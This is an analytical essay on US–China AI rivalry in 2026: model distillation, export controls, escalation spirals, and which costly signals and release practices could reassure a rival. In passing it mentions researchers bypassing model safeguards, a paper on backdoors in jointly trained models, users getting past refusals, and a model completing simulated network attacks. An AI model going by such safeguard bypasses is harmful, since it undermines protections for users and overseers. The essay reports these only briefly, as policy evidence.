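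Evidence about military use of US models comes from Chinese journals. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one, members of a military unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise computer code and trained smaller models on the summaries. They reported no significant difference in quality. In another, researchers at the North University of China, which has ties to the arms industry, used Claude to help build a tool they suggested using to monitor social media. Reuters then checked the papers and found about two dozen more cases, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. Reuters' total of more than 80 papers and patents includes Cheung's, so the two reviews are not independent evidence.

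The reviews provide convincing evidence that researchers linked to the Chinese military have trained models on the outputs of American models, but some details are less certain. Cheung thinks the unit that used GPT-3.5 may belong to the Rocket Force, while Reuters describes what appears to be the same unit as one for military intelligence and cyber warfare. Three of Cheung's footnotes seem to be in the wrong order, which makes the claims they support harder to check. He also cites one paper as an attempt to hide distillation, but judging by its title, it is about planting backdoors in models that many computers train together, which is a different problem from copying Claude.

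The papers also describe old and fairly weak teacher models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Cheung says that publication takes one to two years, so the papers set a minimum for what the military can do now. But it can also download strong Chinese models, and nobody has shown that copying American ones gave it an ability it could not have got from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

It is even harder to tell how much distillation contributed to the models that alarmed Washington. Cheung cites an experiment in which researchers bypassed Chinese models' safeguards and Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude. But a model could pick that up from chatbot answers on the web, without anyone deliberately copying Claude. The timing also weakens the charge that Moonshot distilled Fable, because the June order meant the public could use Fable 5 for only about two and a half weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot could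 have collected answers in that time and used them late in K3's training, but it had much longer to copy older Claude models.

In November, a person close to the Chinese companies told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, The Business Times reported. This is the best evidence that distillation matters, though it comes from one anonymous source who may have preferred to blame the Americans. Still, a company that doesn't distil would have no reason to care about the safeguards.

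Whether distillation is theft is also open. One Chinese legal scholar argues that copyright does not cover it, because copyright protects how a text expresses something and distillation takes only what the model does. He thinks American companies' contract terms are practically unenforceable, and proposes that Beijing let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee. The American agencies did not say that Beijing ordered the copying, only that it was likely aware of it.

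Still, this exchange fits a spiral better than anything else in the sequence. K3 came out days before the threats, officials named it, and they would probably have complained more quietly without it. The Chinese commerce ministry treated the September advisory as "further evidence" of American hegemony, and beliefs harden this way in a spiral. But American officials had good reason to think that some distillation was going on, and Chinese officials had good reason to think that Washington wanted to hold them back, since Bessent had said of AI that there is "no day after tomorrow if China wins". So better information about each other would have removed only part of the dispute.

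### The October draft and the November rule

On October 16 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, according to the Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026).

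The ministry's explanation gives little support to the view that the draft is retaliation for the September advisory or the start of a retreat from open weights. An American official could still read it either way. *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported that the ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. A retaliating government might say the same, but other evidence supports the ministry. Seventeen of the 40 technologies concern solar power and biomedicine, and Chinese officials had discussed limits on access to models with Alibaba and ByteDance in early July, before K3 and the American threats.

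The draft is also narrower than Lutnick's June order in one respect. It would cover a restricted model that a company deploys overseas but not foreigners' access to it through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and it would exempt technology that is already public. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro later that month and, as usual, planned to release the weights afterward.

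The timing of a government measure is evidence of a reaction to a model release only if officials mention the release or the measure fits that model and not others. Companies now launch strong models so often that almost anything a government does will follow one within a few weeks. The draft came 24 days after Anthropic and OpenAI both released major new models on September 22.

The American rule of November 16 is better evidence that a release led to a government response. Commerce required licences for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese developers from renting computing power there, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In July Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, which links K3 to the rule. But the idea was older than K3. The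 Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give Commerce power over this kind of renting, was already before Congress in June. K3 may have sped up a measure that people in Washington already wanted.

The rule also looks like a move in trade talks. The Treasury, whose secretary negotiates with China, wrote it with the National Security Council, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). It took effect on November 19, the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. But a negotiator seeking a concession would usually threaten a rule before the meeting and offer to drop it, rather than issue it first. Trump's officials were also divided over chip sales and preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The timing could reflect a plan, or one faction getting its way just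 before the trip.

The distinction may not matter much to Beijing. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The rule hurts Chinese companies. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, and the person who described its delays thought the rule could push the launch into 2027.

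### Who gains from the idea of a race

Rendall and colleagues note that many Americans already believe a race with China is under way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, and three co-authors argue that American technology companies did much to spread that belief because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. The Transformer article on Silicon Valley draws on their paper, and one of them also edits Transformer.

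Much of their evidence is older than the Chinese releases that alarmed Washington. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money to help his company compete. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, when California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million defence contract.

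OpenAI's advice on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. OpenAI's executives stood to profit if officials believed them, as did Mulliner, the arms maker who warned Britain about German guns in 1909.

A claim can still be true when the people making it profit from it. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and several Chinese founders say they are pursuing AGI. The Transformer article accepts that some people who talk of a race are "true believers". It also traces the 2022 chip controls largely to officials and researchers who were not selling anything and feared that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Several of the institutions involved received money from Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, as the article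 discloses.

American companies also disagree with each other. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which Nvidia calls "misguided". Nearly 200 American startups have asked the government not to cut off Chinese open models. The June order hurt a leading American AI company, and the November rule can't have pleased chip sellers. Lobbying therefore explains Washington's defence contracts and light regulation better than it explains the controls at issue in 2026.

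Lobbying can also contribute to a spiral. If companies have spent years telling officials that China is racing to beat America, officials will react more strongly to each new Chinese model, which means a higher k in Richardson's equations. People in China hear this message too. The Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". It came out during an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, where a Chinese participant said that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it shows how a slogan meant for Americans could weaken advocates of guardrails in Beijing, the people Washington would most want to hear from.

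### What has held escalation back

Beijing made conditional threats of countermeasures in July, September and November. It described the controls it did propose, in October, as routine. Washington was restrained in some ways too. After the July threats, the three agencies' advisory in September recommended defences for American companies and imposed no penalties. By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a think tank's count reported by S&P Global.

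A harsher step would have endangered both governments' plans. Trump and Xi expected to meet in September and again in November. By mid-October their officials had made progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Chinese companies want foreign customers and American startups want cheap Chinese models, so either government would have hurt its own companies by restricting those models. In Richardson's model, these potential losses raise a, the restraint on each side's own build-up.

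It is too early to say whether the existing restraint is enough to prevent a spiral. The measures have grown more serious over the year, from accusations in the spring to a rule in November that could delay Chinese models by months. Some of the restraint depends on one administration's priorities. Four congressional committee chairmen asked the Commerce Department in October 2025 to act against Chinese technology in several high-risk sectors, and members were still asking in July why it had not. No law prevents the department from adding Chinese AI companies to the blacklist again, and it could resume whenever the president decides that he has less to gain from talking to Xi.

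## What makes a signal of restraint believable

The meetings that Trump and Xi planned for 2026 gave officials on each side more chances to say that their country wanted safe and peaceful AI. Such statements, which scholars call cheap talk, are almost no evidence of a government's intentions, because a government that planned to use AI against its rival would say the same. It would even have more reason to, since the rival might then become less cautious. If honest and dishonest governments are equally likely to make a promise, then by Bayes' rule the promise should not change the listener's belief about whether the government is honest.

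A promise is believable when the sender backs it with something a dishonest sender wouldn't copy. A car maker might offer a ten-year warranty, which costs little if the cars are reliable but could ruin the company if they aren't. Game theorists call this a separating signal because it lets the receiver tell honest senders from dishonest ones. When both kinds send the same signal, which is called pooling, the receiver can't tell them apart. A signal can work without hurting an honest sender much, as long as a dishonest one would be hurt too much to imitate it.

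### Four ways to pay

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for governments to send costly signals. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a promise so publicly that voters or allies would punish it for backing out. It loses nothing if it keeps its word. A government sinks costs when it spends something now that it can't get back, whatever it does later.

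In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next, which leaves two other possible combinations. Suppose the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally. The construction is a sunk cost. The upkeep, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a NATO base with 20 warheads, is an installment cost, because it is incurred in future years whether or not anyone attacks.

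A reducible cost is one that a sender incurs now but partly recovers if it does what it said it would do. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, spends money now, but the shelters reduce the harm it suffers if it fights. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. According to Quek, this was one of the key reports Khrushchev received just before he proposed a settlement.

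In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models; a vote in an international body |
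| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building test facilities; licensing and registration rules for algorithms |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continued verification of AI systems; tools that track the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by keeping its word | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Some signals, such as thorough model testing, would show that a government is careful without showing that it is peaceful. An army planning an attack would also want well-tested models that it understood. Tracking chips comes closer to distinguishing a restrained government from one that is only pretending, provided foreigners can see the records, because a government with a large secret project would have the most to lose from showing them.

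Quek tested the mechanisms in a December 2017 online experiment with 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
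|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only comparisons along a row are informative. A threat with no cost should be equally believable in all four rows, so the differences in the first column presumably come from the wording. Low sunk, tied-hands or installment costs made the threat no more believable than one with no cost. High costs helped, although the gain for installment costs was small enough to be chance. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. If officials think like these participants, a small cost adds little credibility unless the sender can recover it by keeping its word. But the participants were judging a threat between two imaginary countries with no history, which is very different from judging a promise made by Washington or Beijing.

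### Claude's delayed release

The CSET report also examined signals from companies. Anthropic had already developed its chatbot Claude when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until March 2023, after another company had released a similarly capable product. The report credits Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off elsewhere, and classes the business Anthropic gave up as an installment cost.

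The report is more critical of OpenAI. In March 2023 the company published a system card for its new model GPT-4. The card described the model's risks and the tests it had gone through, and was written partly to reassure rivals. Researchers liked it, but CSET judged that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, not as a signal, but the launch affected rivals more than the system card did. They hurried to respond, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

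Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her in an email, arguing that the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach, according to a *New York Times* account summarised by Futurism. He then tried to remove her from the board, and weeks later she joined the vote that removed him, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. He returned in less than five days. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a *New Yorker* report that he had set board members against each other to force her out.

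Altman had some grounds for complaint, since Toner, a director of his company, had publicly praised a competitor's caution during an investigation. But she had written the paper as a researcher, and it was about how policymakers can read intentions. It is unclear how much the paper contributed to the board's vote against him.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was real evidence of restraint, because a company that cared only about growth would have been unlikely to hold back a working chatbot. But few outsiders knew about Claude in 2022, so the delay could persuade most people only once they learned of it later. A reputation for caution probably also helped Anthropic recruit staff and win customers, which would have offset part of the cost of waiting.

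The 2022 delay was also a poor guide to Anthropic's later releases. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and its successors, which it described as frontier models. When the company amended a core safety principle as competition grew, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accused it of dropping a "veneer of safety". Anthropic's defenders could reply that its circumstances had changed more than its values, but even then the delay would not have helped anyone predict what it released.

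The case shows less about states. A Chinese official who had known about Claude in 2022 could have learned that Anthropic was cautious, but nothing about the American government, which didn't make the decision. Anthropic also risked some revenue, whereas a state that holds back risks its security. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

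Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* sets a standard that could apply to both countries. A company or a military has to demonstrate that its AI is not a significant danger to third parties. Postponing a launch doesn't meet that standard, because it doesn't show what the developer or its government will do with the model afterwards.

### Threats and promises

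Much of the research on costly signals, including Quek's experiments, concerns threats. Reassurance has the opposite aim, since the sender has to convince its rival that it would not attack even if it could. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that this is systematically harder than making a threat believable.

Signals of restraint can be hard to believe partly because power changes over time. A weak state that plans to bully others once it is strong has good reason to behave well in the meantime. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which cooperated with American-led institutions. American observers could learn little about China's intentions from this, because a hostile China would also have cooperated to avoid opposition while it grew. But rising power makes a threat more believable, because a state that would fight now will be even more willing to fight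 when it is stronger.

In AI, each government can see the other as the rising power. Washington sees a Chinese economy that has grown for decades and Chinese models that keep improving, while Beijing sees American labs that might suddenly pull far ahead. Each can therefore discount the other's good behaviour, because an enemy waiting to grow stronger would behave the same way.

Honest reassurance is also risky. A government that intends to fight loses nothing by committing itself publicly, because it would be penalised only for backing down. But a peaceful government that cuts its forces becomes more vulnerable to its rival and to third countries. Even sincere states therefore tend to make only modest gestures, which insincere states can easily copy. According to Yoder, arms control agreements have the same weakness, because they are convincing mainly when they favour the other side, which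 is when a government least wants to sign them.

Public promises of restraint are also less binding than public threats. Voters often punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but may not mind one who breaks a promise of restraint to a foreign adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for backing down from a threat, or didn't punish them at all. A 2025 survey experiment on East Asia by M. Takei found that reputation can still make assurances believable. Both findings could hold if foreign governments care more about a broken promise than voters at home do, but reputation would then make a promise believable only while the government making it still cared about its standing abroad.

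Finally, a rival may not know which of its concerns a friendly gesture covers. If Washington agreed to warn Beijing about AI accidents, Chinese officials might wonder whether they could infer anything about US intentions toward Taiwan. If Washington were hostile, it would want them to think they could. In a territorial dispute, by contrast, a state usually wants its opponent to know exactly what it cares about most, so that it can win concessions on that.

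### Why an aggressive state will pay more to look peaceful

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not "trample" it, that is, use overwhelming AI power to end its independence. They think such power may not be possible, but fear of it alone could tempt a rival into preventive war, an attack to stop an opponent before it becomes too strong.

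In the model, State A is developing powerful AI and State B is watching. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first chooses a signal that reduces its own payoff by m. B then either attacks, in which case each side loses c, or waits. If B waits, A gets a decisive advantage and can exploit it. If A does, B loses V_B, which is larger than c. An aggressive A gains V_D from this, but a restrained A gains nothing. If A leaves B alone, both get 0.

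Suppose A tries to prove its good faith by paying a cost, m, that it can't recover. If B attacks, A loses c = 10, whether it is restrained or aggressive. If A pays for the signal and B waits, a restrained A loses only m, so it will pay up to 10. An aggressive A gains V_D = 50 minus m, so it will pay up to 60.

An aggressive state will send a signal that costs up to 60, and a restrained state would rather be attacked than bear a higher cost. The aggressive state will therefore send any signal the restrained state would send, so the signal can't distinguish them. This holds for any positive V_D, because an aggressive state will accept a cost of up to V_D + c and a restrained one only up to c. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A bears them whatever it does with its advantage.

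A state that means its threat will usually give up more to be believed than one that is bluffing, because the state that most wants a piece of territory is also the one that would fight for it. When states try to look peaceful, one that is lying has more to gain from being believed than one that is sincere.

Kydd's peaceful states could still stand out, because a greedy state gave up more by holding back than a peaceful one did, whereas wasting money hurts both equally. But Kydd's signal also failed when the first round mattered too little compared with later rounds, and a decisive advantage in AI would make the later stakes enormous. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Incentives that bind a state today may mean little once AI has made it far richer and stronger, so a fine that looks ruinous now might be trivial when it comes due.

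Tying hands avoids part of the problem, because A incurs the penalty m only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive A will then leave B alone if m is at least V_D, which is 50 in the example. Both kinds of state will send the signal, so B still doesn't know which one it faces, but it doesn't need to know because neither will attack it. B could tell them apart from the signal only if m reached 60 and the aggressive state preferred fighting a war immediately to gaining an advantage and leaving it unused.

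A penalty that large may be hard to impose. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won, and other countries might have no way to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest therefore see more promise in reducible costs. The United States could put valuable assets in escrow with a third party and get them back only if it kept its commitment. The deposit would still have to outweigh the gains from domination, and nobody has tried anything like it on this scale. A penalty could also start automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, a formal complaint of a serious violation would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

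A state could also try to make exploitation impossible, for instance by building AI models that refuse to help with it. But users have repeatedly got models to do things that their developers tried to prevent. The rival would also have to check that the models it knows about are safe and that no secret ones exist. Nixon renounced biological weapons without inspections, and these checks would be harder than those inspections would have been. Even a model that refused to design weapons might produce research that others could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor that didn't refuse.

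Patell and Guest argue that reassuring an adversary serves the United States and is not a needless concession, because a war with a major power would be terrible even if America won. They also point out that during the Cold War Washington at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. Their case assumes that a preventive attack is a serious possibility, which other analysts they cite consider unlikely.

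### When aims may change

Even a perfect signal shows only the sender's present aims, which may change. A government may lose an election, or its leaders may become more ambitious as they get closer to dominance. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem, because in signalling theory a sender's "type" is the set of characteristics that the other side can't see.

Suppose B is certain that A is restrained today, but thinks there is a probability p that A will turn aggressive before it gets its advantage. If B waits, it gets 0 with probability 1 − p and loses V_B with probability p:

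average result of waiting = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−V_B) = −pV_B

If B attacks, it gets −c. Waiting is at least as good as attacking when −pV_B ≥ −c, and dividing both sides by −V_B turns the inequality round:

p ≤ c ÷ V_B

With c = 10 and V_B = 100, the limit is 0.1. If B puts the chance of a change at 5%, its expected loss from waiting is 5, so it holds back. If it puts the chance at 20%, the expected loss is 20, so it attacks even though it believes A is sincere.

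The 10% limit also has to cover doubts about A's present aims. If B thinks there is a 5% chance that A is already aggressive, it can tolerate only about a 5.3% chance that a restrained A will change. Even if B is sure that A is restrained now, a 2% chance of change each year adds up to just under 10% after five years and passes 10% in the sixth. American presidential terms last four years, so a rival looking six years ahead has to guess the outcome of at least one presidential election. If the rival expects to catch up sooner than that, a shorter promise may be enough.

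Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases where rivals have several doubts at once. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive AI advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 30% chance that Washington would use it against China. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 7.5%, which is below the limit even without any signal of restraint. If slightly higher estimates pushed the risk over the limit, modest reassurance could bring it back down. The limit also rises with c, the damage from war. If c were 50, as it might be between two nuclear powers, B would tolerate a risk of up to 50%.

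The formula gives less hope of preventing arms races than of preventing wars. In the model B can only attack or wait, but a real government can also build more data centres, steal a rival's models or prepare to sabotage its power supply. If a build-up costs B only 2 and protects it as well as a war would, the limit falls to 2 ÷ 100, or 2%. American reassurance could therefore be good enough to prevent a war and still leave Beijing with sound reasons to race.

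### The same signal, different receivers

The model also assumes that B interprets the signal correctly. Jervis found that people fit news into what they already believe, which suggests that they will treat costly gestures the same way. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun (2020) tested this in *The Price of Peace*, using two survey experiments on the American public. People who needed the least reassurance were the most likely to change their minds after a costly signal. The signals therefore pushed opinions further apart, whereas standard theory predicts that they would bring them closer together.

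If governments behave this way, a gesture of restraint will mostly persuade officials who were already inclined to trust the sender, and a security ministry may be the last to be convinced. Officials aren't ordinary members of the public, but Quek cites a study in which a very senior group responded to costly signals much as a national sample did, so the difference may be smaller than it seems. The finding also suggests a problem for any test of signalling theory, since a rival might dismiss a gesture because the sender gave up too little or because it was determined to dismiss it anyway.

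### The slowdown call of September 2026

Americans offered something like a signal of restraint on September 12, 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development, and Altman backed the idea, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant growing less.

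Asked about the essay on Monday, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

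Beijing acknowledged the dangers. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, had just warned that AI threatened the country's own political, economic and social stability (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

When executives at the American labs publicly endorsed a slower pace on a Saturday afternoon, Chinese officials could see them risking only their reputations. That made it a little harder for the executives to back out, but a lab that meant to keep racing could have made the same endorsement. The labs still had to work out how to slow down, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described as the harder part. Ten days after the endorsement, Anthropic and OpenAI both released major new models. The releases didn't break a promise, since the companies must have had those models nearly finished and hadn't said they would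 stop releasing any, but they gave Chinese officials no further evidence that the labs would give anything up to slow down.

The clearest burden in Amodei's essay fell on China. According to ABC News, he thought China getting ahead would be very dangerous, and not only for Americans, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. His reasoning is coherent, because if American labs slowed down while China bought all the chips it wanted, China might take the lead. But an American who wanted to lock in his country's advantage would support the same package, and would like it more than one who feared only for safety. Amodei's support for it therefore could not show which of these motives he had.

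The executives also couldn't speak for the US government, whose aims matter most to Beijing. On Sunday President Trump played down the calls to slow AI development and said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". CSET suggested in 2023 that commitments can be more credible when public and private leaders send the same message. Trump's message conflicted with the executives', and only he controlled the export rules and the armed forces.

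A real slowdown would have been a different kind of signal. On the measure most favourable to China, the American lead is about three months, so American labs might have lost all of it by visibly stopping for that long. A government set on dominance would be very reluctant to allow that. A peaceful government would also be reluctant, for the reasons Yoder gives, and Chinese officials would have had trouble confirming that the labs had stopped work on unreleased models.

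Signalling theory correctly predicts that a gesture requiring so little sacrifice would fail to reassure Beijing, but the failure is only limited evidence for the theory. Guo objected to the offer's hostility, not to how little the United States would give up, and the Global Times objected to the chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put the Chinese question more precisely, asking what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. A country that is behind also has a good reason to refuse any freeze, however sincere, because a freeze would keep it behind. Only a large American sacrifice could show whether Beijing was objecting to the size of the gesture or to slowing down at all.

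A journalist had asked a Chinese spokesman about a businessman's essay, and Washington had not proposed anything like it, so it is also too strong to say that China rejected an American offer. The two governments did make progress in official talks on notifying each other of AI incidents, which did not require either side to slow down or give up any chips.

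## Which release practices calm a rival and which alarm it

The slowdown call in September gave Chinese officials little to judge except words. A model launch gives them more to judge, because the developer has to decide who may use the model, what to publish about it and whether a government sees it first. These decisions may ease a foreign official's fear of what the model can do or of what the rival state wants, but a practice that eases one fear can leave the other unchanged.

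### Open weights

A rival learns more about a model from its weights than from anything else a developer can publish. American and British testers of Kimi K3 could reach the model only through Moonshot's servers, which limited what they could learn. When the weights are public, US officials have less excuse for overestimating a Chinese model than their predecessors had for overestimating Soviet bombers.

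A developer that releases a model openly can't take the file back, cut off a hacker who has downloaded it, or stop a competitor from selling access to it. But giving up this control has done little to persuade Americans that China means well. On November 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He didn't single out open models, but they are probably part of his complaint.

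After K3's launch, The Wire China suggested that Beijing might now need to limit open models, although openness had suited the government until then. If Beijing did so, American testers would lose their best view of Chinese AI. An American official who had treated the open releases as evidence of a plot should, by Bayes' rule, find their end somewhat reassuring, but she might well accuse Beijing of hiding its progress.

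Releasing models openly would have much greater downsides for American labs than for Chinese ones. Publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would answer Chen Yixin's complaint about closed American ecosystems, but it would also give every criminal group a model that can complete a simulated network attack. A leading company would also lose its advantage by publishing its weights, whereas a company that is behind gains users. China's openness is therefore weak evidence of its aims, since a lagging country would find openness attractive whatever its intentions.

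### Restricted release

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a set of expert comments from around June 2026, wrote that Chinese officials had sought access without success. The European Union's cyber agency had also been waiting and had been invited only the week before. By then Anthropic had added 150 organisations to the original small group.

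The delay in European access should have mildly reassured Beijing, since a developer that also withholds a model from friendly countries is probably just being careful. That reassurance fades as those countries gain access, and once most friendly governments have the model and China doesn't, the model's users start to look like an alliance.

A rival can see some of the partners' names and whatever scores the developer publishes, but not what the partners do with the model, so a programme to repair software looks much like a programme to break into it. Chinese security contractors admitted that they had no comparable tool to respond with. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that winners and losers would depend on who led in building "offensive and defensive systems" with AI agents. These statements are some of the best evidence that a restricted release can speed up a rival's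 work on attack capabilities. Zhou sells security products, though, and a public launch of Mythos might have alarmed him just as much.

A developer can make its exclusion of Chinese users from a model less alarming without giving them access. If Mythos finds a flaw in Chinese software, Anthropic can report it to the Chinese company that makes the software, which can check the flaw for itself. Fixing the flaw would close a possible way for American spy agencies to get into Chinese networks, which an American government preparing an attack would be reluctant to allow.

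### Announcing a capability and withholding it

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption algorithms that protect the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. *Anthropic和OpenAI罕见联合声明 共促密码学安全升级* (2026) ("A rare joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI"), a Chinese news report from the next morning, says the companies told the American government at once and discussed with it what to publish and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not reveal their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

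Defenders need to know where an ordinary software flaw is to repair it, but a bank can replace its encryption without knowing how the old kind fails, so secrecy about methods does less harm here. The companies also named the replacement, the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency, which rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

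An agency that hoped to read foreign messages with these methods would have wanted to keep them secret, because it loses access to each network that switches. The announcement is therefore decent evidence that the companies, and the officials they consulted, put defence first. But switching takes months or years, and anything already recorded stays readable afterwards. The companies see no direct threat to the public. A cautious official in Beijing would still assume that Washington knows more about the weaknesses than her own government does, and she would probably be right. She would be wrong, though, to conclude that the Americans were already reading Chinese traffic, or that the labs had been working for the National Security Agency all along.

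The Chinese report repeats the companies' account without suspicion, and its headline presents the statement as a joint push for better security. It quotes no Chinese official, so it is evidence of what Chinese readers were told, not of what the security ministry thought.

Claims that outsiders can't check have a poor record, as Khrushchev's missile boasts showed. Unlike him, the two companies usefully paired their claim with a remedy that anybody can adopt. If a company announced only that it had something powerful, a rival could do nothing but imagine what it was.

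### Publishing dangerous test results

When a developer publishes its model's results on hacking or biology tests, rivals can use those results instead of guessing. A Chinese planner who knows that Mythos completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts can prepare for an attacker that sometimes succeeds. Without that figure, the planner might have to prepare for one that always succeeds.

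Publishing the number also draws attention to the danger and gives competitors a target to beat. NSFOCUS, the Chinese security company, put those Mythos results into a sales proposal. According to the Asia Society analysis, the American officials who designed the June 2026 executive order on frontier models classified the hacking benchmark because they worried that a public threshold could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive operations.

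How much a safety finding reassures a rival depends on who publishes it. A developer that reports its own model's dangers is admitting something awkward, even if it also makes the product sound impressive, whereas a government that reports flaws in a rival's model is making a case against it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this when he presented CAISI's tests of DeepSeek as evidence of American dominance. A test score for a Chinese model would probably be more reassuring if the Shanghai AI Laboratory published it and CAISI then got the same result. The laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025, so Chinese researchers already have some of the vocabulary for such a comparison.

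### Removing a dangerous ability

Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

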